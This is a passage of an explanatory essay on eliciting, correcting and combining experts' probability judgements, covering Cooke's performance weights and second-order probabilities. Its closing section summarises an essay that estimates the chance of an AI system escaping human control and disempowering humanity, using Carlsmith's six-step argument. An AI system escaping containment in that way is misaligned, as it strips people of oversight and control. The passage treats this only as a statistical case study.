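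Abdellaoui and colleagues studied real people's beliefs, and allowing for the students' errors made little difference to the average curves. But they assumed that every student's belief followed a beta curve, so their error term doesn't cover uncertainty about the curve's shape.

Questions about a statistical model's parameters are especially hard to answer, because many parameters have no everyday meaning. Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*, instead ask about data the expert could observe. For a model of human growth, the expert gives probabilities for ranges of male height at several ages, and an algorithm finds the beliefs about the parameters that best explain those probabilities.

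The noise in these answers follows a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to a list of probabilities that add up to 1. If the model predicts a probability P, the stated probability has a variance of

P(1 − P)/(α + 1),

where a higher α means less noise. This is almost the same as Paaß's binomial model, with α in place of the number of cases.

Hartmann and colleagues tried the method on five doctoral students in computer science. They give detailed results for one, whose answers about heights had an α of 6.9. At a probability of 0.3, that implies an error of 0.16, similar to the noise in the earlier student experiments. But α also falls when the growth model can't reproduce a student's beliefs, so part of this error may come from the model.

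With the new method, the student's distribution for adult height had a mean of 174.5 cm, close to the 174.6 cm in a published fit to real growth data. Direct questions about the parameters gave a mean of 176.2 cm. The new method did worse on one of the growth-rate parameters, giving 3.3 when both the direct questions and the published fit gave 1.2. For the timing of the growth spurt, it gave 13.4 years with a standard deviation of only 0.1, while the published value was 14.6. All five students felt more confident in the new method's results, but a distribution this narrow and this far from the published value suggests that their confidence may not be a reliable sign of accuracy.

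*PriorWeaver* (2025) extends this idea by having analysts build an imaginary dataset that represents what they know. Its user study compares this with setting parameters directly, especially for people who have never done Bayesian analysis.

### Learning a belief from comparisons

With the newest methods, experts compare or rank possibilities instead of giving numbers. An expert may find it hard to state the correlation between height and weight, but can easily say whether tall, heavy adults are more common than tall, light ones. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2024), in *Preferential Normalizing Flows*, infer a density over several quantities at once from many such comparisons or rankings.

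If the expert always picked the more probable option, the answers would reveal only a ranking. They would be the same whether the expert thought one option twice as probable as the other or a hundred times as probable. Noise helps because an expert makes more mistakes when the options are close. In a common model of such choices, an expert with belief density p picks x over y with probability

1/(1 + [p(y)/p(x)]^(1/s)),

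where s is the noise level. If x is four times as probable as y and s is 1, the expert picks x 80 percent of the time.

But the expert would also pick x 80 percent of the time if x were 16 times as probable and s were 2, so no number of comparisons alone can separate the expert's certainty from the expert's noise. If the belief is a normal curve and the analyst assumes twice the true noise level, the inferred variance will be half what it should be. Asking the expert directly for one range, such as the middle 50 percent of their belief about one of the quantities, could settle the scale, though any error in that answer would affect the width of the whole distribution.

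Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, treat the noise level as known. Their method starts from the distribution of the options the expert picks. This distribution is wider than the expert's belief, because the expert has to pick one option even when both are improbable. It is about 2.2 times as wide in a one-dimensional example from the 2024 paper. The earlier method sharpens the distribution by roughly the same amount everywhere, but the 2025 paper proves that the correct amount varies from place to place, and its method estimates that amount from the comparisons.

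The new method reduced one standard measure of error by more than half on simulated beliefs about two to four quantities, but by only 9 percent on beliefs about 16 quantities. These tests used 1,000 comparisons per quantity, so a belief about two quantities took 2,000. A human expert spending ten seconds on each comparison would need more than five hours. A demonstration with 200 comparisons also worked well, but Mikkola and colleagues warn that the method may be unreliable with fewer than about 100 per quantity.

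Instead of testing their methods on people, both papers used a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, as a substitute expert on houses in California and compared the inferred beliefs with data on real houses. The distributions were similar in several respects. This is encouraging, but nobody knows what the language model's beliefs were, and if they were mistaken, an accurate method would have produced a poor match. The 2025 test also used only 220 comparisons for eight features of the houses, or fewer than 30 per feature, and Mikkola and colleagues warn that the method may fail even with considerably more than that.

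## What should a listener believe after hearing experts?

A patient deciding whether to have an operation wants to know the probability that it will succeed, and the surgeon's belief matters only as evidence about that. In the external approach of Lindley and colleagues, the analyst is a listener who uses the expert's statement to revise their own probability for the event. That probability can differ a lot from the listener's estimate of what the expert believes. In the earlier example, where the expert said 0.82, the estimate of the expert's belief was 0.80, but the listener's probability for the event was 0.92.

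### From the expert's number to the listener's

In that example, the prior is even. The expert's log-odds average μ = 1 if the event will happen and −μ = −1 if it won't. The spread of beliefs is τ = 1 and the noise is σ = 0.5.

The expert's statements therefore follow a bell curve centred on μ before events that happen and one centred on −μ before events that don't. Both curves have variance σ² + τ² = 1.25. To see how strongly a statement s favours the event, the listener divides the height of the curve around μ by the height of the curve around −μ. The logarithm of this ratio is

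[(s + μ)² − (s − μ)²]/[2(σ² + τ²)] = 2μs/(σ² + τ²).

With an even prior, this is also the listener's log-odds for the event. The listener multiplies the expert's log-odds by 2/1.25 = 1.6. A stated probability of 0.67 (log-odds 0.7) becomes 0.75 (log-odds 1.12), and a stated probability of 0.82 (log-odds 1.5) becomes 0.92 (log-odds 2.4).

The listener can end up more confident than the expert, even though the expert knows the subject better, because the listener uses the expert's number only as a signal. The signal's strength depends on how often the expert gives that number before events that happen and before events that don't. Lindley and colleagues imagine a meteorologist who always says 0.6 before a rainy day and 0.4 before a dry one. Anyone who knows this habit can be sure of rain on hearing 0.6.

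The expert in the main example is too cautious in a similar way. If the listener knew the expert's belief b exactly, the listener's log-odds would be 2μb/τ² = 2b. So events that the expert believes are 73 percent likely happen 88 percent of the time.

### When to adopt the expert's number

With an even prior, the listener should adopt the stated number unchanged if 2μ = σ² + τ². Without noise, the condition is 2μ = τ². This condition describes an expert who reasons correctly, though Lindley and colleagues knew of no simple interpretation of it. If an expert starts from even odds and applies Bayes' theorem to evidence that follows one of two bell curves of equal width, the expert's log-odds will have a variance of twice their mean.

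Noise makes even this expert's statements too extreme. With μ = 0.5, τ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the multiplier is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so the listener should lower a stated 0.82 to 0.77. If μ were 1 instead, the listener should raise it to 0.92, and the listener can't tell from one statement which value of μ is right. Noise always reduces the multiplier, so the listener should adopt a more extreme probability than the expert stated only if the expert's beliefs are cautious enough to outweigh the noise.

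If the event doesn't have an even chance beforehand, the listener must also work out whether the expert has already allowed for that. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the expert's average log-odds when the event is and isn't going to happen. The listener's log-odds are then

prior log-odds + (μ₁ − μ₀)/(σ² + τ²) × [s − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2].

Suppose 10 percent of patients with certain symptoms have a disease (−2.20 in log-odds), a doctor gives one of these patients a 0.3 chance of having it, and the multiplier is 1. If the midpoint between the doctor's average log-odds for sick and healthy patients is −2.20, the doctor has already accounted for the base rate, and the listener should adopt 0.3. If the midpoint is 0, the doctor has ignored the base rate, and the listener should lower the probability to 0.05.

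All of this assumes the expert is honest. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) contrasts the Bayesian approach, in which the listener treats an honest expert's statement as data, with game theory, in which the expert chooses a message to influence the listener's decision. In Crawford and Sobel's game-theoretic model, an expert whose preferred decision differs from the listener's can convey only a rough range in equilibrium.

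For example, suppose the truth is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, both sides want to minimise a squared error, and the expert wants the listener's estimate to be 0.05 too high. The expert can then credibly send at most three messages, which mean "below 0.13", "between 0.13 and 0.47" and "above 0.47". A listener who applies the formula to such an expert's exact number will treat it as more precise than it is. Consulting a second expert with the opposite bias can help.

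### Several experts

Suppose three experts each give an event a probability of 0.67. Their average is 0.67, but if each has some evidence that the others lack, the listener should be more confident than that. How much more depends on r, the correlation between the experts' statements given the outcome. r measures whether the experts err together, as two doctors might when they read the same blurred X-ray. Experts who know their subject also tend to agree because they are all tracking the truth, but r excludes this agreement.

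If n experts are equally good and every pair has the same correlation, the listener adds up their log-odds, divides by 1 + (n − 1)r and applies the same multiplier as before:

listener's log-odds = 2μ/(σ² + τ²) × (sum of stated log-odds)/[1 + (n − 1)r].

With the multiplier of 1.6, three independent experts who each say 0.67 (log-odds of 0.7) give the listener log-odds of 1.6 × 2.1 = 3.36, or a probability of 0.97. If r is 0.5, the listener divides the log-odds by 2 and gets 1.68, or a probability of 0.84. The table shows the listener's probability when every expert says 0.67.

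| Correlation given the outcome | 1 expert | 3 experts | 10 experts | Unlimited experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.97 | over 0.999 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

It is hard to believe that ten lukewarm forecasts justify near-certainty, which is a good reason to doubt that real experts are independent. In the bottom row, the experts share a single belief and differ only in their noise. Since τ² makes up 1/1.25 of the variance in their statements, r is 0.8. Asking more experts averages out the noise and reveals the shared belief, but it can't give the listener more information than that belief contains.

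### Pushing an average away from one half

Analysts often average experts' forecasts and then push the average towards 0 or 1. The formula gives a reason to do this. Suppose each expert is well calibrated, so the multiplier for a single expert is 1. The listener should then multiply the average log-odds by

n/[1 + (n − 1)r].

For three experts with a correlation of r = 0.5, this factor is 1.5, which moves an average of 0.67 to 0.74. As the group grows, the factor approaches 1/r, which is 2 in this case. Each expert is right to be cautious given what they know, but the group has more evidence than any member.

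Pushing the average away from one half is right only when the event had an even chance beforehand. Suppose three calibrated doctors each give a patient a 0.3 chance of having the disease with the 10 percent base rate, and r is 0.5. Each doctor's evidence raised the log-odds by 1.35, from −2.20 to −0.85. Together, their evidence should raise the log-odds by 1.5 × 1.35, which makes the probability 0.46. Pushing the average away from one half would wrongly lower it to 0.22.

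An analyst usually can't measure r and has to estimate the size of the push from past questions. Suppose a group's average forecast was 0.7 on 20 past questions and 16 of the events happened. Moving 0.7 to 0.8 takes a multiplier of 1.6 on the log-odds. But the observed frequency of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.09, and multipliers from 1.1 to 2.5 give probabilities within one standard error of it, so 20 questions are too few to tell whether the push should be slight or drastic.

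Even a well-estimated multiplier can be wrong for a new question. If the experts used different sources in the past but have now all read the same briefing, r will be higher and the multiplier should be smaller. Doubling the log-odds of an average forecast of 0.80 moves it to 0.94. This improves the expected Brier score by 0.02 if such events happen 94 percent of the time, but worsens it by the same amount if they happen 80 percent of the time.

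### Learning each expert's errors

The formula for a single expert is a straight line in log-odds, a + bs. With enough of the expert's past forecasts and their outcomes, the listener can fit a and b directly by logistic regression instead of estimating μ, σ and τ separately. If b is above 1, the expert has been too cautious, and if it is below 1, the expert's statements have been too extreme. The constant a corrects for probabilities that are consistently too high or too low.

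This kind of recalibration suits a weather forecaster, who makes hundreds of similar forecasts a year and soon learns the outcomes. Few other experts have such a record. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

When records are short, a hierarchical model can help by assuming that similar experts make similar errors and estimating each expert's errors from the others' records as well as their own. *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models* (Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi, 2020) applies such a model to six fisheries experts' estimates for 20 fish stocks. The experts estimated the current mass of fish in each stock as a share of its mass before fishing began. These are estimates of quantities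 rather than probabilities of events, but the listener has the same problem of correcting an unreliable source.

The experts tended to overestimate depleted stocks and underestimate healthy ones, so no constant correction would work. Perälä and colleagues instead represented each expert's bias as a smooth curve that depends on the stock's true state. A separate parameter measured how much the expert's estimates scattered around the curve. In one version of the model, experts with similar experience also shared part of their curve.

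To test the method, Perälä and colleagues left out one stock at a time, learned the experts' errors from the other 19 and estimated the missing one. They scored each method by how much probability density it gave to the true value, compared with a uniform distribution that ignored the experts altogether:

| Method | Typical density at the true value, relative to ignoring the experts |
|---|---|
| Best hierarchical model | 1.18 |
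| Equal-weight average of the experts' distributions | 1.04 |
| Best single expert, uncorrected | 0.99 |
| Worst single expert, uncorrected | 0.001 |

The six experts were individually no better than ignorance, but after the correction they were slightly useful as a group. In the model's estimates, four were consistently informative and the other two had little influence. The average gain was small mainly because the estimates failed completely for one or two stocks. Although the model included a term for occasional large errors by good experts, in one version a single very bad judgement about one stock made the average result much worse than ignoring the experts. The versions in which similar experts share part of their curve seemed less vulnerable to such outliers.

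Correcting bias can also magnify noise. Suppose an expert's average estimate rises by only 0.05 when the true value rises by 0.10. The listener has to double the differences between the expert's estimates to undo this, which doubles the random errors too. The method also relies on the new case resembling the old ones. Perälä and colleagues point out that if two systems are so different that an expert's judgements about them are unrelated, the record from one gives no information about the other.

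### Cooke's performance weights

Roger Cooke's Classical Model, the most widely used method that relies on track records, averages experts' answers without correcting them. The analyst asks the experts test questions about quantities in their field whose values the analyst knows or will soon learn. The experts' results determine how much weight each of them gets in the average. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes the calculation.

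For each quantity, an expert gives three values that they think it has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values. The analyst counts how many true values fall in each range. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.

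With ten test questions, an expert whose counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1 gets 0.83, the highest possible score. One whose counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3 gets about 0.002, because six of the ten true values fell outside ranges that should contain 90 percent of them.

An information score then rewards narrow ranges. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, while one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.14. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst usually chooses the cutoff at which the weighted average performs best on the test questions.

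Calibration dominates the weights because it varies much more than information does. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies in which the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. But small differences between good scores can mean very little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who give the same ranges on ten questions and differ only in four of their middle values. One expert gets those four values exactly right but scores 0.39, while the other scores 0.83. This happens because a true value equal to the expert's middle value counts as falling in the range below it, which makes the counts uneven.

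### Do the weights work on new questions?

Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when both were scored on the same questions used to set the performance weights. This is a weak test, because the weights could reflect experts' luck on those questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this objection to an earlier comparison of 45 studies, which also used Cooke's own formula to judge the results.

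The quantities the analyst wants to know usually remain unknown, so researchers check the weights on test questions they have set aside. Most simply, they leave out one question at a time, set the weights with the rest and see how well the weighted average predicts the missing answer. Colson and Cooke report mixed results from such tests. In one analysis, performance weights predicted better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Another team found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when it expanded the analysis to 40.

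Colson and Cooke think leaving out one question is unfair to performance weights. In their example, two experts give a coin a 0.8 and a 0.2 chance of landing heads. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts get equal weight and the average forecast is 0.5. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail a probability of only 0.32. The objection is reasonable, but the example also shows how far a single question can shift the weights.

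Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with 80 percent of the test questions and scored the forecasts on the other 20 percent, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

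Performance weights beat equal weights on the product of calibration and information because their ranges were narrower. Their average calibration score on the held-out questions was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this a good trade, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5 and both methods come close to that. But the tests have little power to detect poor calibration, because a study with ten test questions leaves only two for scoring. A listener who would suffer badly from a surprise may reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights give.

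Performance weights also seem to improve best guesses. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors typically 1.65 times as large as those from the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 1.46 times as large as those from the median of the equally weighted distribution. Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging whole distributions, which needs no test questions. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

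The differences in performance between experts are at least partly real. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel to simulate scores that depended only on luck. Experts' scores differed far more in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, and the odds against this happening by chance were a million to one or more. But it is hard to identify the better experts from a handful of answers. Colson and Cooke found that experts' weights varied greatly when based on only a few questions and became fairly stable at about 70 percent of the full set.

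Choosing a cutoff adds to the risk that the weights reflect luck rather than skill. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports simulations with eight experts and 20 test questions whose answers were correlated. With the best-scoring cutoff, one or two experts got nearly all the weight, and the forecasts of 40 new quantities were little or no better than with equal weights. Without a cutoff, performance weights reduced the error score by 13 to 19 percent. The simulated experts were as skilled on the new questions as on the test questions, which may not be true of real experts.

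Results from regular forecasting are less favourable to performance weights. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) found that they made little difference to forecasts of COVID-19 cases in the United States. For deaths, they helped or hurt depending on how the analysts filled in missing forecasts. A method that improved the combination of computer models worsened the combination of human forecasts. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, a 2026 study of inflation surveys, describes the equal-weight average as hard to beat. No forecaster in its data took part in every quarter, so the analyst had to compare records from different periods.

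Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 test questions for most studies, instead of the eight to ten Cooke originally suggested. They also want the test questions to match the real ones in field and format. For a parasite that has just appeared in a new species of oyster, no past data exist, so analysts have to ask about the same parasite in another oyster or a related parasite in the same one. It isn't clear how well skill carries over to different questions. In a couple of studies Hanea and Nane cite, experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

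Cooke also proposed a version for the probabilities of events, but Hanea and Nane note that analysts have rarely used it and that it needs many more test questions. So a listener who wants the probability of one event, but has only a dozen answers about quantities from each expert, has little basis for weighting the experts unequally.

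## Do probabilities of probabilities mean anything, and when do they matter?

Putting a probability distribution over a probability is controversial. If a probability is just how strongly someone believes something, it is unclear what is left for that person to be uncertain about. Mosleh and Bier (1996), in *Uncertainty About Probability*, try to reconcile the practice with the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. They name Bruno de Finetti, a founder of that view, among the theorists who rejected the practice.

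Probabilities of probabilities are easier to make sense of when they describe uncertainty about someone else's beliefs. An analyst can be unsure what an expert believes, just as the analyst can be unsure of the expert's age, though a belief, unlike an age, may not have a definite value.

### An endless regress

Savage had complained that nobody could say precisely what makes an opinion "sure". He also feared that second-order probabilities would lead to an endless regress. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.7 might be only 60 percent confident in that number. They might also be unsure of the 60 percent, so they would need a third-order probability, and so on.

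An analyst can usually avoid adding more levels of probability by averaging. Suppose an expert says 0.8 and the analyst, who has a flat prior, can't decide whether the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 or 0.8 in log-odds. Giving each an even chance and averaging the two second-order distributions produces a single distribution with a standard deviation of 0.63 in log-odds. If the analyst is also unsure of the weights, and thinks 60:40 and 40:60 are equally likely to be right, those average to 50:50 and the distribution stays the same. Higher levels affect the result only through their averages, so the analyst can stop when another level wouldn't change the average.

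Lindley and colleagues discuss a different regress. They use the analyst's probabilities to repair the expert's, so the analyst's have to be coherent. If they aren't, someone has to repair them first, using probabilities that may also need repair. They see no way out except to assume coherence at some point, and they assume it of the analyst. They anticipate the objection that it is arbitrary to assume the analyst is coherent if people are fallible. They reply that the fallible expert and the coherent analyst can be the same person in a hasty mood and a reflective one.

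The assumption is easier to defend with a computer, because a program that derives every conclusion from one prior and one set of measurement distributions will give coherent answers. But coherence doesn't make the prior or the measurement distributions sensible, and Lindley and colleagues admitted that nobody had yet shown people could assess them for realistic problems.

### Is there a belief to measure?

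Robert Winkler objected in 1967 that experts construct a probability distribution when someone asks for one, rather than already having one in mind. Oakley and O'Hagan reply that this increases an analyst's uncertainty about the expert's distribution. Their reply explains why an analyst shouldn't take the stated numbers at face value, but it is only partly convincing, because if the expert has no definite belief, it is unclear what the analyst's wider distribution describes.

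Pearl raises a similar puzzle. Suppose people have a mental thermometer that takes a statement and returns how certain they are of it. It is unclear how anyone could apply the thermometer to one of its own outputs, since an output is a degree of certainty and not a statement. Pearl's solution is to treat the assessment as an event. When someone thinks about rain and arrives at 0.7, that is an event in their mind, and other people can assign probabilities to it.

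This solution suits the measurement view because an analyst can define the underlying belief as something observable in principle. Lindley and colleagues compare this belief to the "true score" in psychological testing, which test theorists usually define as a person's average score over many independent repetitions of a test. By analogy, an expert's underlying belief would be the average answer the expert would give if asked many times with no memory of earlier answers. This average can exist even if the expert constructs every answer on the spot.

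However, averages of this kind needn't be coherent. If an engineer's answers average 0.7 for a bridge surviving a flood and 0.4 for it failing, the averages sum to more than 1, so they can't represent a coherent belief. The analyst can still compute the nearest coherent pair, 0.65 and 0.35, but that pair is a proposal for what the engineer should believe rather than an estimate of what the engineer believes.

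*A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (Gaifman, 2016) leaves the interpretation of its mathematics open. The "true" probability can be an objective one, an expert's, or the one a person would eventually reach with fuller knowledge. The last interpretation gives an analyst another way to answer Winkler. An expert with no settled belief today may still reach one after a week of study, and the analyst can be uncertain about what it will be. But studying brings in new information, so the later belief may differ from today's answer for reasons other than noise.

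### Do second-order probabilities reduce to ordinary ones?

Kyburg argues that second-order probabilities are meaningful but redundant. Suppose someone thinks the right probability of rain is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8. Their own probability of rain must then be the average, 0.6. A ticket that pays a dollar if it rains is worth 60 cents to them, so they would expect to lose 10 cents by selling it for 50.

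The same averaging works for any decision. Kyburg writes each option's expected value as an average over the possible outcomes and then over the possible probabilities. Rearranging the sums gives a single ordinary distribution over pairs, each with one outcome and one candidate for the right probability. Kyburg concludes that second-order probabilities add nothing conceptually, whether the first-order probabilities are beliefs or physical facts such as the bias of a die.

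The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Hugh Mellor disagreed. As Kyburg reports, they thought second-order probabilities could represent psychological facts that first-order ones can't, especially how beliefs change. Someone might think a woman in a blue suit has a 0.8 chance of choosing a blue tie, yet be ready to abandon that estimate after seeing her choose once. The same person's 0.5 probability of heads on a coin toss would hardly change after one toss.

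Skyrms also used second-order probabilities to derive Richard Jeffrey's rule for learning from unclear evidence. Suppose a glimpse in dim light raises your probability that a cloth is blue from 0.5 to 0.8. You think it has a 0.6 chance of selling tomorrow if it is blue and 0.2 if it isn't. The rule gives a new probability of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52 that it will sell. It assumes that the glimpse didn't change the 0.6 or the 0.2. Kyburg accepts the derivation but points out that this assumption is wrong when someone is trying to learn the conditional probability itself.

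Pearl goes further than Kyburg and argues that an ordinary model of the world already contains the spread in a probability. In an example from de Finetti, a football fan gives a team a 0.4 chance of winning, plus 0.1 for each of three conditions that is met: the star player avoids suspension, the field is dry, and the players are promised a bonus. The fan gives these conditions probabilities of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2, so the overall chance of a win is 0.4 + 0.1 × (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.2) = 0.53. Without the fan stating any second-order probability, the model implies that this chance could end up anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, depending on which conditions are met, with a standard deviation of 0.078.

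If the fan learns that the star will play and that the forecast favours a wet field, the probability rises to 0.56 and the standard deviation falls to 0.063. Pearl equates confidence in a probability with this kind of stability.

The spread depends on which facts the fan considers. De Finetti warned that a clever choice of facts can produce any spread. Suppose a hidden bell will ring if a fair coin lands heads. Once you know whether it rang, the probability of heads is 0 or 1, but the bell's presence doesn't make anyone less confident in the 0.5 beforehand. Pearl therefore excludes an event's effects and counts only its direct causes, plus other possible causes of anything already observed. *The Random Conditional Distribution* (Tavares, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) leaves the choice to the user. A mountaineer using its programming language might look at how expected rainfall varies with the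 season when choosing a date, or with altitude when choosing a peak.

These arguments weaken the measurement view less than they may seem to. An expert's belief is a fact about a person, so an analyst can include it in an ordinary probability model along with the weather and the star player's suspension. The reduction shows that the second-order distribution needs no special kind of probability, but it leaves the analyst just as uncertain about the expert.

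### Ranges instead of distributions

Others think averaging throws away something important. Dubois, in *The limited expressiveness of single probability measures*, distinguishes uncertainty due to natural variation from uncertainty due to missing information. A probability of 0.5 can describe a coin tossed a thousand times or a claim someone knows nothing about. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* connects this with the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can quantify, and uncertainty, which they can't. Subjectivists see no difference between the two. Hosni (2016) says in *Towards a Bayesian Theory of Second-Order Uncertainty* that some critics reject the whole Bayesian approach because it has difficulty representing ignorance.

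The main alternative is to describe a belief with two numbers. In Peter Walley's version from the 1990s, a person's lower probability is the highest price they would pay for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens. The upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell one. For the coin from the gambler's basement, these might be 40 and 60 cents. At prices in between, the person may decline to buy or sell.

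Suppes (1974), in *The Measurement of Belief*, defends such ranges as inexact measurements. He writes that almost everyone in the field feels uneasy about always asking for the next decimal. Savage's theory yields exact numbers partly because it assumes that people can compare any event with long sequences of coin flips. A patient might judge that surviving an operation is more likely than getting at least one head in two flips (0.75), but less likely than getting at least one head in three (0.875). To narrow the range, the patient would need to consider longer sequences, and Suppes doubts that this would help anyone decide about surgery. Even if rationality requires people's comparisons to be consistent, it doesn't require them to keep making finer ones.

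With a range, no one has to invent a shape for the second-order distribution when an expert gives only limits. Ranges can also respond sensibly to evidence. In one of Walley's models, someone who starts knowing nothing about a frequency has a range from 0 to 1. After 7 successes in 10 trials, the range narrows to between 7/12 and 9/12, or about 0.58 to 0.75.

But ranges often leave a decision open. Someone with a range of 0.4 to 0.6 can't use it to choose a side of a bet at even odds. The limits can also be as noisy as any other number, as Rainey's changing limits for the Alaskan waves illustrate. And when an analyst has measured an expert's noise, a range discards useful information. If past retests show that errors of 0.2 are rare and errors of 0.05 are common, the analyst has good reason to give the middle of the range more weight than the ends. A range therefore suits an analyst who knows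 too little about an expert's errors to justify a distribution.

### When the spread matters

One machine is known to have a 50 percent chance of succeeding on each trial. A second machine was built in one of two ways, with equal probability, and its chance of success is either 20 or 80 percent. For a bet on a single trial, the right probability of success is 0.5 for both.

For two trials, they differ. The first machine succeeds twice with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For the second, the probability is the average of 0.2² and 0.8², which is (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34. In general,

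probability of two successes = mean² + variance,

and the variance of the second machine's success rate is 0.09.

The owner of the second machine can also learn from its results. After one success, a rate of 80 percent is four times as likely as a rate of 20 percent. The probability of success on the next trial is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. For the first machine, it remains 0.5.

Sometimes evidence changes the spread of a second-order distribution but not its mean. Pearl imagines a defective mint whose coins are 49 percent double-headed, 49 percent double-tailed and 2 percent fair. The first toss of a coin from this mint has a 0.5 probability of landing heads. If it does, the probability of heads on the second toss rises to 0.99. But if the second toss lands tails, the coin must be fair, so the probability of heads returns to 0.5 and later tosses won't change it.

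The chance to learn can change a decision. Suppose a doctor has ten patients to treat, one after another. The standard drug works for 55 percent of patients, and a new drug works for either 20 or 80 percent, with equal probability. For a single patient, the standard drug is better. If all ten get it, the doctor can expect 5.5 successes. If the doctor instead tries the new drug on the first patient, continues with it after a success and switches back after a failure, the expected number is

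0.5 + 9 × (0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.55) = 6.0.

If the new drug were known to work for exactly half of patients, trying it would only lower the expected number of successes.

### Does this apply to an expert's belief?

These examples are about an unknown frequency, and only part of what they show applies to an unknown belief. Suppose an expert answers "0.8" by email, and the analyst can't tell whether that is the probability of a flood or of no flood. To the analyst, the expert's probability of a flood is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. An analyst who would adopt the expert's probability if it were known should use 0.5 for now.

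The spread affects whether the analyst should ask the expert to clarify, even though the flood happens at most once and there is no run of successes to predict. Suppose a flood would cost $100, insurance against it costs $40, and the expert's belief is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The analyst's probability of a flood is then 0.5, so without clarification the analyst should buy insurance. If the expert clarifies that the belief is 0.2, the analyst can go without insurance and expect to lose $20. If it is 0.8, the analyst still pays $40. The average cost falls from $40 to $30, so the clarification is worth up to $10. It would be worth nothing if the analyst already knew that the expert believed 0.5.

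For repeated events, as with the gambler's coin, the analyst needs to know more than the expert's probability for a single trial. An expert who gives each of two trials a 0.5 probability of success may be thinking of the second machine and give two successes a probability of 0.34. The analyst can find this out by asking for the probability of two successes, or by asking how much a success on the first trial would change the expert's probability for the second.

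### Multiplying several uncertain steps

Uncertainty about beliefs matters more when an analyst multiplies them. Suppose an accident requires one failure and then another, and the analyst thinks the expert's belief about each step is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The average of the product is

mean of the first × mean of the second + covariance.

If the analyst's errors about the two beliefs are independent, the covariance is zero and the average product is 0.25, the same as if both beliefs were known to be 0.5. If the errors are shared, so that both beliefs are 0.2 or both are 0.8, the covariance is 0.09 and the average product is 0.34. The same arithmetic applies to two trials of the second machine, because those trials share an unknown success rate.

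The effect grows quickly with the number of steps:

| Number of steps | Mean, independent errors | Median, independent errors | Mean, fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.026 | 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.13 |

With six steps, shared errors make the mean more than eight times as large. Independent errors don't change the mean, but they put the median far below it. Two low values among the six make the product tiny, and even six high values give only 0.26.

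The analyst has to multiply the means of the second-order distributions, which can differ from the stated probabilities. Suppose an expert says 0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds. With a flat prior, the median of the second-order distribution is 0.05, but the mean is 0.064, because an error of a given size in log-odds raises the probability more than it lowers it. If an accident requires three such steps, the mean of the product is about twice the product of the stated probabilities, even when the errors are independent. For stated probabilities above one half, the mean is lower than the stated probability.

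### Should the mean or the median guide decisions?

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by Bates (also published under the name Froolow), shows how much can depend on this choice. It estimates the probability that an AI system escapes human control and permanently disempowers humanity. The essay adapts a six-step argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose steps include alignment being hard and people failing to contain a misaligned system. Forty-two readers of online forums gave a probability for each step, assuming that the earlier steps had occurred.

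Multiplying the typical answers to each step gives 18.7 percent. Bates instead drew one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3 percent. Bates's best estimate was 1.6 percent, using the geometric mean of odds, which averages the log-odds and converts the result back to a probability. The essay's main conclusion is that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

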